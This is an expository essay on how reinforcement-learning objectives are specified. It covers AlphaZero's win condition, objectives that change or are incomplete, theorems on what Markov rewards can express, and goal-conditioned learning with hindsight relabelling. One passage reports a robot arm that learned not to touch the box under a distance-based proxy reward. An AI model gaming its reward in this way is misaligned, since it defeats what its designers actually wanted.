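# Reinforcement learning when the objective changes, is incomplete or has to be learned

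## What a fixed win condition does for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Without being shown the right move, the program tries things, receives a number that measures how well it has done, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Engineers have applied the method to walking robots, online advertising and chatbots, but its best-known results come from board games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

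A *win condition* is a rule, fixed before play, that defines which outcomes count as victory. Wars and elections mostly lack such a rule, but Go and chess each have one, and a computer can apply it.

### The vocabulary, with AlphaZero as the case

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The rule that produces this number is the *reward function*. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its *policy*. In chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as castling rights, and an action is a legal move. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to a final one, which in chess is a game.

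A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model that combines the states, the actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Chess fits this model if we treat the opponent as part of the environment, so that each of the opponent's replies has some probability.

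An agent usually cares about more than the next reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where each $r$ is a reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps only 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ it looks no further than the next reward. The *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy, and training is a search for a policy with a high value from the start.

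AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has a very simple reward function. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain that the rules of the game score the final position +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. There are no earlier rewards and no discounting, so the return from every position in a game is the final result, $z$. The value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position from which the program would win half its games, draw 30 per cent and lose 20 per cent has a value of 0.3.

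A neural network takes in the board and puts out two things: a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of the value, $v$. Before each move in training, a search procedure runs 800 simulated lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet tried much, and it returns an improved set of move probabilities, $\pi$. After the game, training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce

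$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Apart from $z$, which is set by the game's scoring rule, everything in the formula comes from the program's own estimates. The search applies the same rule whenever a simulated line reaches the end of a game.

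With only the rules of chess and a fixed win condition, AlphaZero went from random play to overtaking Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, in four hours of training. Stockfish judged positions by features that human experts had chosen, such as material, mobility and king safety, which AlphaZero was not given. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Google DeepMind (2018) later reported that AlphaZero also won further matches, including some against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

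### Four jobs for one number

Search and neural networks mattered here, but so did the reward, which served several purposes at once. Outside board games, a single reward no longer serves all of them.

A fixed win condition ranks all outcomes. Of any two finished chess games, either one was better for White or they were equally good. The numbers assigned to the outcomes also rank gambles. A certain draw is worth 0, and so is a coin toss between a win and a loss, so AlphaZero should be indifferent between them. Many football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw. On AlphaZero's scale, that would put a draw at −1/3 and make the coin toss the better choice, so a program trained on it ought to take more risks. The ranking also determines what does not matter. In Go, a win by half a point earns the same +1 as a win by fifty, so the program has no reason to protect a large lead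 beyond what it needs to win. A designer who wanted it to win by large margins would have to write a different reward.

The reward also lets a computer score every game without a human. A program that decides without human judgment whether a goal has been met is called a *success test*. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, or more than 1,300 games a second, which is far too many for people to score. Because the rules might have let a chess or shogi game run too long, the engineers added a debatable but computable convention that any game past a maximum length counted as a draw.

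A fixed win condition also keeps the objective constant during training. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 updates, and the meaning of a win never changed as its play improved. A checkmate in the first hour counted as much as one in the last, so later learning could build on earlier learning. If the rules had changed halfway through so that a stalemated player lost instead of drawing, many endings with a king and pawn against a lone king would have turned from draws into wins. The network's values for those endings would have been wrong, and so would its values for the middlegame positions that lead to them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that every MDP has at least one optimal policy, and that researchers have therefore come to think of learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They want the field to study agents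 that keep adapting instead. Thinking of learning as a search for a solution does little harm in a board game, because the objective doesn't change. But AlphaZero's objective was constant only within a single game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of the three games, using the same algorithm but not carrying over the learned weights.

Finally, the players' rewards are opposite, so when White gets +1, Black gets −1. One network can therefore play both sides and learn about both winning and losing from every game, against an opponent of about its own strength that is trying to get the opposite result. This is *self-play*, training against copies or earlier versions of the same agent. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also used the shared win condition to compare versions. A new version began generating the training games only after it had won 55 per cent of its games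 against the best earlier one. If Black were rewarded only for keeping its queen as long as possible, White could still learn to beat it, but the practice would prepare White poorly for an opponent that was trying to win.

### How objectives fall short

Objectives in war and politics seldom do all four jobs, and they can fail in several ways.

An agent has a *non-stationary objective* when its reward function changes over time. Objectives changed this way in the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United Nations called for help to repel the attack. By October, after the landing at Inchon, the aim had grown to unifying Korea. By the summer of 1951, with China in the war, the US government was ready to settle for a ceasefire near the old border. What an agent learned about driving north in October 1950 would hurt its performance the following year.

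Others are *underspecified*, meaning that the stated form leaves open which of several reward functions is intended. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. Governments then disagreed over whether this covered helping the rebels to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. The wording fits both readings, but they would require different military campaigns.

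When people can judge particular cases but cannot state the objective as a formula, the agent has to learn the objective from their judgements. The United States wanted "pacification" in South Vietnam, which nobody could measure from a map. From 1967, American advisers graded thousands of hamlets every month on a scale from A to E. A machine-learning engineer might fit a *reward model* to such grades. This is a learned function that predicts how people would judge an outcome and serves as the reward in training. The result would be a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A hamlet's grade can rise because life there has become safer or because a new adviser grades more generously.

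There may also be several objectives and no agreed trade-off between them. In the spring of 1944, Eisenhower wanted to bomb the French railways to keep German reinforcements away from the Normandy beaches. Churchill feared that the raids would kill thousands of French civilians. Both men wanted the landings to succeed and the French to be spared, but they did not agree on how many civilian deaths a day of German delay would justify. A single reward function covering both objectives has to specify that trade-off.

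The enemy also had not agreed to the same scoring in any of these wars. A program that practised by playing both sides would first have to guess what the other side wanted.

### An unwritten objective and an indeterminate one

Each of these failures can conceal either of two situations, and a great deal depends on which it is.

A minister might tell the generals only to bring about "a stable settlement". If the minister could, with enough time, compare any two settlements, say which was better, and keep to those answers, then an objective exists but is *unwritten*. Finding out what the minister wants and putting it in a form that a program can use is hard, but it has a right answer.

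The objective may instead be *indeterminate*, meaning that for at least some pairs of outcomes there is no fact about which is the greater success, so questioning can't uncover one. This could happen if the minister has never decided how much territory is worth how many lives, the cabinet is divided, and no constitution, vote or principle determines which member's view counts.

A reward function can represent a tie, as AlphaZero's does by giving every draw a 0, but not two outcomes that are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. This is because it gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Abel and colleagues illustrate incomparability with the philosopher Ruth Chang's example that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. They suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable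 in a similar way. Two peace treaties may also be incomparable if one is better on territory and the other on lives.

A small improvement to one option gives a rough test of whether two options are tied or the ranking has a gap. Suppose a government cannot choose between a peace that keeps a border province and a peace that comes a year sooner, and the first is then improved by a small trade concession. If the two had been exactly equal, the government would now choose the first, so if it still cannot choose, they were not equal. The test is not conclusive, because a government that has a ranking but has not worked it out would hesitate in the same way.

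The same problem occurs in preference data. If a hundred officials compare the two treaties and sixty prefer the first, they may all share one aim and report it slightly unreliably, they may have a hundred different aims, or some of them may have had no view until someone asked. A reward model fitted to their answers will produce a number in all three cases, and we can't tell from the number which case it was.

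The historical examples are also hard to classify. Churchill and Eisenhower may each have had a fairly definite trade-off in mind, in which case each man's objective was unwritten, while the alliance as a whole may have had none. Russia and China abstained on the Libya resolution when they could have vetoed it. If the states that let it through never shared one understanding of it, a program has no original meaning to recover. Most campaigns are probably mixtures, in which nearly everyone on a given side ranks annihilation below any negotiated peace, but the ranking of the possible negotiated settlements has gaps.

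The lack of a fixed win condition may limit only today's techniques, or it may limit reward-driven strategic learning as such. On the first view, people who fight wars and elections do have goals, and the kind of learning that mastered Go can carry over once programs can learn those goals, follow them as they change and combine them where they conflict. This view fits the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. On the second view, the limit lies in the contests themselves. Where there is no fact about what counts as success, whoever writes the reward function has to invent a standard, and the program learns to meet a standard that nobody else has agreed to.

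## Which goals a reward signal can express

Before training a program for a task that has no written win condition, someone has to express the task as a reward function. According to the reward hypothesis, this is always possible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

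Sutton and three DeepMind colleagues later made a bolder claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence arise because they help an agent collect reward. To collect as many round pebbles as possible, for example, an agent that gets +1 for each one might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and even build a company. They suggest that almost any reward would produce such abilities if the world is rich enough. They offer this as a conjecture, and their evidence comes from Go, chess, Atari games and robots that grasp objects, where success is easy to score.

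The claim that maximizing a reward can produce intelligence is independent of the claim that a reward can express any goal. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become very intelligent, but this would not show that a count of pebbles, or of anything else, captures what a cabinet wants from a war.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed the thesis of *Reward is enough* as "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that reward maximisation explains learning, language or evolution. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raised the objection most relevant here in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that agents can learn a good deal from reward, but they think the reward should be a list of numbers (a vector), one for each objective, rather than a single number (a scalar).

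Silver and colleagues defend a single-number reward as the general case and say it can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that it is a special case, a list of rewards with one entry, and that weighted sums miss some of the possible trade-offs and cannot represent a strict order of priority. An agent that receives only the sum also has trouble when the weights change. Suppose a government decides during a war that civilian lives should count for twice as much. A program that has kept separate estimates for lives and territory can recombine them, while one that has learned only from the total has to learn again.

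Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is suggestive but not decisive, because an animal has only one body to move, so something in it must still determine which drive prevails. Their point about games bears more directly on conflict. A game with finitely many players and moves may have no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) when payoffs are lists of numbers, though it always has one when each player's payoff is a single number.

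### A simple order that no ordinary reward expresses

The usual reward in reinforcement learning is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found that a reward of this kind cannot express some very simple tasks. In one of them, the agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state.

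A supply convoy might drive from its base to a depot every morning and back every evening, taking either the coast road or the hill road each way. To make an ambush harder, the commander orders it never to return by the road it took that morning. Two of the four policies obey the order. The designer of a Markov reward can choose four numbers: $a$ for driving out by the coast, $b$ for driving out through the hills, $c$ for returning by the coast and $d$ for returning through the hills.

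| Policy | Obeys the order? | Reward for one day | If $a=3$, $b=1$, $c=2$, $d=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast out, hills back | Yes | $a+d$ | 8 |
| Hills out, coast back | Yes | $b+c$ | 3 |
| Coast both ways | No | $a+c$ | 5 |
| Hills both ways | No | $b+d$ | 6 |

The rewards of the two obedient policies add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do those of the two disobedient ones. No choice of the four numbers can make both obedient policies score higher than both disobedient ones, because the obedient pair would then have the larger sum. In the last column, both pairs add up to 11, and one obedient policy has the best score but the other has the worst. The two sums also remain equal under discounting over many days, which multiplies all the morning rewards by one factor and all the evening rewards by another.

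A reward that depends on the history solves the problem. The designer gives the convoy a reward of 1 in the evening if it takes a different road from the one it took that morning, and 0 otherwise, so policies that switch roads receive 1 a day and the others receive 0. Alternatively, the designer can include the morning's road in the state at the depot, which makes the same reward Markov.

Here the agent has to remember only one fact. Other tasks need far more memory, and the number of possible histories grows very fast. An agent that chooses between two roads on each of thirty trips has more than a billion possible histories. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards.

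They also distinguish a strict standard of success, under which the acceptable policies must all score equally and above the rest, from a looser one, under which they only need to score above the rest. Suppose the commander forbids only taking the hill road both ways. No Markov reward meets the strict standard, because giving the other three policies equal scores forces $a=b$ and $c=d$, and then the forbidden policy scores the same. The designer can meet the looser standard by giving a lower reward for the hill road on each trip.

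Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, provided the environment is finite and the designer knows it completely. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and they drew 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived cases, but people do not choose their aims at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would encounter one.

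Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments although no single reward works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write the reward, even if the task is clear.

### The five conditions

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of what the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a Markov reward can capture these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them to show when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number.

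*Completeness* means that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A government that can neither rank two peace settlements nor call them equally good violates this axiom.

*Transitivity* means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cabinet can violate it even if each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three ministers are deciding what to do with an occupied province. The first ranks annexation first, then partition, then withdrawal. The second ranks partition first, then withdrawal, then annexation. The third ranks withdrawal first, then annexation, then partition. By two votes to one, the cabinet prefers annexation to partition, partition to withdrawal, and withdrawal to annexation, so no one can represent its preferences by giving each option a number and ranking higher numbers above lower ones.

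*Independence* means that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. A limit on average losses can break it. Suppose a general must gain as much ground as possible while keeping expected losses to at most 100 men. Plan A gains 2 kilometres and loses 100 men, and plan B gains 10 kilometres and loses 150. Plan B exceeds the limit, so the general prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the operation goes ahead. Plan B's expected losses fall to 75, which is within the limit, and its expected gain is 5 kilometres, compared with 1 for plan A. The general now prefers B, even though the coin toss doesn't change what either plan would do once started. Bowling and colleagues use a task with the same structure to show that the theorem does not cover some goals with constraints of this kind.

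*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A government violates continuity if it wants a better trade deal but would accept no risk of nuclear war to get one, however small. It prefers the deal to the status quo when the risk is zero but not when the risk is even one in a trillion, so no gamble between the deal and nuclear war is exactly as good as the status quo. This is the strict priority that Vamplew and colleagues had in mind. Few governments seem to hold it consistently, though, since governments carry out military exercises near nuclear-armed rivals for gains much smaller than survival.

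The axiom that Bowling and colleagues added is *temporal γ-indifference*. Write $u$ for the utility of a history (a number that represents how good it is), $t$ for a single step, and $t \cdot A$ for that step followed by the future $A$. The axiom then amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step may make the difference between two futures matter less, but it may not reverse which of them is better. The convoy's orders break this rule. After driving out by the coast, the convoy should prefer to return through the hills, and after driving out through the hills it should prefer the coast. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference or remove it, but cannot turn it round.

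When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history takes the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is a reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the remaining steps, $h$. It resembles the ordinary return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Preferences that satisfy only von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms can still be expressed by a reward function, but the reward may depend on the entire history. At each step, the designer sets the reward to the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. The convoy example is a simple case of this method because the agent only has to remember one road. In the worst case the agent has to remember the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward at all.

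Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it assumes that a consistent goal lies behind the inconsistent choices. That may be true of a minister who has an aim but hasn't written it down, and false of one whose aim is indeterminate.

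### Priorities, caution and a line of retreat

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, worked out what a Markov reward can express in three common kinds of task. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Training on a hard problem seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also guide the choice between flawed ones.

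For tasks with several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This rules out a strict order of priority, except in trivial cases. It also rules out judging a policy by its worst result on any objective, counting how many targets it meets, and maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum. Suppose an aid agency supplies two towns and judges itself by the worse-supplied one. Where the next truck should go depends on which town has received less so far. A Markov reward cannot take that into account unless the state includes past deliveries.

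Skalse and Abate compare their result with economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which concerns a group where each member has a utility function and the group has one too. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member's expected utility is the same for both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so allies who want one reward function for a joint campaign still have to agree on how much each ally's aims count.

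Caution about risk causes a different difficulty. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. An ordinary agent picks the gamble, because its average is 5.5. Economists model a cautious person by making each further unit count for less, for instance by taking the square root of the total. The safe policy is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that no new reward has a total that always equals the square root of the old total, provided that the discount factor is at least 0.5, that the original reward does not make every policy equally good, and that the new reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. The designer can stretch or shift the total, but neither changes the agent's attitude to risk.

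A Markov reward cannot always express risk aversion, because rewards arrive one at a time and the value of the next unit to a cautious agent depends on how much it already has. In chess, the only reward comes at the end, so the designer can change the reward for a draw. In other tasks, the designer can add the running total of rewards to the state. Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities holds for tasks where one of these methods is available, but not for Markov rewards in general.

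The remaining kind of task is *modal*, meaning that it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is an instruction always to be able to return to the starting state, which the agent can obey without ever returning. For any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction, because the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others. But no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment, because the list depends on the environment. Compiling the list also takes the detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

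The theorems don't rule out learning these tasks by trial and error. Researchers have written special algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. The theorems limit what a designer can express with a single Markov reward, and other ways of specifying the objective can express more.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) examines one alternative, in which a policy must reach a minimum total on each of several rewards. Two rewards are enough for the convoy. One gives +1 for every trip through the hills and the other gives −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the positive reward totals 0 for a convoy that never uses the hills, about 4.7 for one that only returns through them, about 5.3 for one that only drives out through them, and 10 for one that uses them both ways. Miura sets the minimum at 2 for the positive reward and −8 for the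 negative one. Only the two policies that obey the order pass, because their positive totals are between 2 and 8.

Miura proved that this works for any division into acceptable and unacceptable policies, as long as each policy always takes the same action in the same state and no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. However, the designer has to know beforehand which policies are acceptable, and may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable ones. The convoy has four policies, but a problem with twenty states and two actions in each has more than a million. The method also doesn't rank the acceptable policies.

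*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen ways of specifying an objective, including logical formulas and rewards with a built-in memory. Some can express tasks that others cannot, and the paper concludes that none is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. Like ordinary reward, all seventeen rank policies in a way that makes any two comparable.

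### When neither outcome is better

Extra memory and extra rewards therefore repair some failures, but a reward function still requires the completeness axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues treat this as a problem for the whole field and call the reward hypothesis its third "dogma". They admit that the label is harsh for an idea that began as a hypothesis and led to much of the field's best work. They worry that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts the axioms, perhaps without noticing. Accepting completeness means assuming that experiences as different as eating breakfast and walking on a beach have a common measure. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to be aware of what reward excludes and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give up reward.

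The assumption seems most doubtful when war aims conflict. From early 1952, the main obstacle in the Korean armistice talks was whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go. The United States refused to force them, and the fighting continued until July 1953. A reward function for those talks would have to specify how much more fighting to accept to spare one prisoner from a forced return. President Truman's refusal suggests that he thought the principle worth the additional fighting he expected, but it doesn't show how much he would have accepted per prisoner, and he may never have had such a figure in mind.

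Incomparability matters only where one aim has to give way to another and the people entitled to decide have no answer. A plan that loses more lives, takes longer and protects fewer prisoners than another is worse however the aims are weighted. Most tactical choices may be like this, or close to it.

Defenders of reward can reply that an agent must choose something. Truman had to sign or not sign, and a program has to output an action. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function. So if a government follows such a rule, its choices are optimal under some reward function.

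This shows that incomparable values need not prevent anyone from acting, but it does little to help a designer. Someone who already knows the right policy can construct a reward that fits it, and Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" on this definition. A designer has to set the reward's numbers before training, when nobody knows that policy. Those numbers also determine what the program does in cases nobody has considered. A rate fitted to Truman's refusal would determine the program's choice with half as many prisoners or twice as much fighting, where Truman might have decided differently or found no answer.

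Another argument for completeness is that others can exploit gaps in a ranking. Suppose the government that cannot rank the border province against the earlier peace has an offer of the province plus a small trade concession, and exchanges this offer for the earlier peace. It then exchanges the earlier peace for the province alone. Neither exchange went against its preferences, yet it has lost the concession. A complete and consistent ranking would prevent this. But the government could also protect itself by refusing any offer worse than one it has already given up. Like the convoy, it would need to remember its past choices, but it would not need an exchange rate between land and time.

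In a more practical version of the reply, Abel, Dabney and colleagues let a designer state a task as a partial ordering, which compares some policies and leaves the others open. A reward then succeeds if it respects every stated comparison, however it ranks the rest. If such a reward exists, an agent that maximises it will not choose a policy when the government has ranked another available policy above it. This may be all that a government with a few firm views can ask for. But the reward still gives every policy a definite value, so it also ranks policies that the government did not compare. One designer might choose a reward that favours the province, and another might choose one that favours the earlier peace. Their programs would recommend different settlements, and the government's stated comparisons would not show which program was wrong.

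## Policies that take the goal as an input

In *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, a single network receives the goal as an input alongside the state and learns to pursue many goals. For example, two designers who would write different reward functions for the same peace talks could instead train one program to pursue either settlement. The government could then ask for the peace that keeps the border province, or for the one that comes a year sooner, without retraining the program.

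A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Its value function, $Q(s, a, g)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy with goal $g$. Each training episode starts with a sampled goal, which normally stays the same until the episode ends.

Every goal needs its own reward function, but a designer can usually write one template for all of them. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a chosen spot on a table. The state includes the arm's joint angles and the position of the box, and the goal is a set of coordinates for the box. If $m(s)$ stands for the part of the state that the goal concerns, here the position of the box, the reward is

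$$r(s,a,g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \|m(s') - g\| \le \epsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. A box that ended within 7 centimetres of the spot counted as delivered. Every step short of the goal costs a point, so a faster delivery earns a higher return. The formula is a success test that a computer can apply to any spot on the table.

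### Why the objective is still fixed

A convoy that must not return by its morning road fits an ordinary reward once the designer adds that road to the state. The same device works for goals. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, who train robots to follow written instructions, treat the pair $(s, g)$ as the state of a larger MDP. Its transition probabilities are

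$$\tilde p\big((s',g') \mid (s,g),a\big) = p(s' \mid s,a)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{g'=g\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if the goal has stayed the same and 0 if it has changed. So the physical part of the state moves as before, and the goal part does not move at all. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,g)\Big],$$

which is its expected return averaged over goals drawn from a fixed distribution, $p(g)$.

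A goal-conditioned agent has a fixed objective, which is to perform well on average over goals drawn from $p(g)$. This average is a single number, and the rule for computing it stays the same throughout training. The current goal is part of what the agent observes. Similarly, an archer who must hit whichever target the judge calls out has a different target each time, but the judge scores every shot in the same way.

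Researchers switch freely between the two descriptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) turned ten goal-conditioned environments into fifty ordinary reinforcement learning tasks by fixing one of five goals at a time and recalculating the rewards. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out that a goal-conditioned environment is indistinguishable from a regular one unless the learning method uses the separation between the goal and the rest of the observation.

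The distribution $p(g)$ can also favour some goals over others without anyone having decided that they are more important. A real network has limited capacity, so if nine training episodes in ten concern one town and the tenth concerns another, it will probably serve the first town better. The frequency of each goal would hardly matter if training were unlimited and the network were large enough to learn the best policy for each goal separately.

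The designer no longer has to specify how goals compare with each other. Keeping the province and the earlier peace can both earn a reward of 0 without being equally good, because the agent never chooses between them. Whoever gives the command makes that choice.

### Learning from a failure by changing its goal

A reward given only at the goal is easy to specify but hard to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, an episode lasts $n$ steps, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 at every step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will practically never see a reward other than −1.

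Their remedy, *hindsight relabelling*, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the row has four bits, the start is 0000 and the target is 0110. The agent makes four flips and ends at 1001.

| Step | Bit flipped | Row afterwards | Reward if the goal is 0110 | Reward if the goal is 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | fourth | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
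| 3 | second | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | first | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

The program stores every step in a memory called a *replay buffer*, along with the original goal and the reward. It then picks a row that the agent reached, in the simplest version the last one, and stores a second copy of each step with that row as the goal and the reward recalculated to match. During training, the program draws steps at random from the buffer and, for each one, adjusts the network's estimate of $Q(s,a,g)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The success at step 4 raises the estimates for the steps that lead to it, and over many episodes the network also learns that flipping the second bit twice wastes steps.

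The trick requires a learning algorithm that is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. It also requires that the goal not affect how the environment responds to an action. Here, the goal influenced which bits the agent flipped but not what happened when it flipped them, so the record of the four flips would have been just as accurate if the goal had been 1001 from the start.

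In 2017, a standard deep Q-network, which learns values with a neural network, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows of bits. With relabelling, it solved the task up to 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$ rows. The agent could have visited only a tiny fraction of these, so the network must have generalised to goals that it had never encountered.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found a similar contrast with the robot arm, which had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The learner solved none of these tasks without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. The best substitute goals were ones the arm reached a little later in the same episode. Training on many goals was faster even when only one of them mattered. On a physical robot, the policy for picking up the box succeeded in two of five trials at first, and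 in all five after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

They also tried rewarding the arm for moving the box closer to the target, which gives feedback at every step. With this reward, neither learner could solve any of the tasks. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. A plain success test had worked better than any of the simple proxy rewards they tried.

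Large spaces remain difficult even with relabelling. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, tested relabelling both on bits and on a point that moves in a continuous space of many dimensions and must come within 0.1 of a target. Relabelling still did well with 50 bits, but its performance in the continuous space fell drastically as the number of dimensions grew.

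### Learning which actions lead where

*Contrastive* goal-conditioned learning uses the same kind of hindsight without computing a reward for each step. During training, the agent learns to match actions with the places they later led to. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a current version. One network, $\phi$, turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and another, $\psi$, does the same for a goal. The score of an action for a goal is the negative distance between the two lists:

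$$f(s,a,g) = -\|\phi(s,a) - \psi(g)\|.$$

For each training batch, the program takes $B$ pairs of a state and an action, and for each pair it samples a goal that the agent reached later in the same episode. It then trains the networks to pick out, for each goal $g_i$, the pair that really preceded it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp f(s_j,a_j,g_i)}.$$

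If the batch has two pairs, and for one goal the right pair is at distance 1 and the wrong pair at distance 3, the fraction is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3})$, or about 0.88. Training pushes it towards 1 by reducing the right pair's distance and increasing the wrong pair's. Meanwhile, the policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the requested goal.

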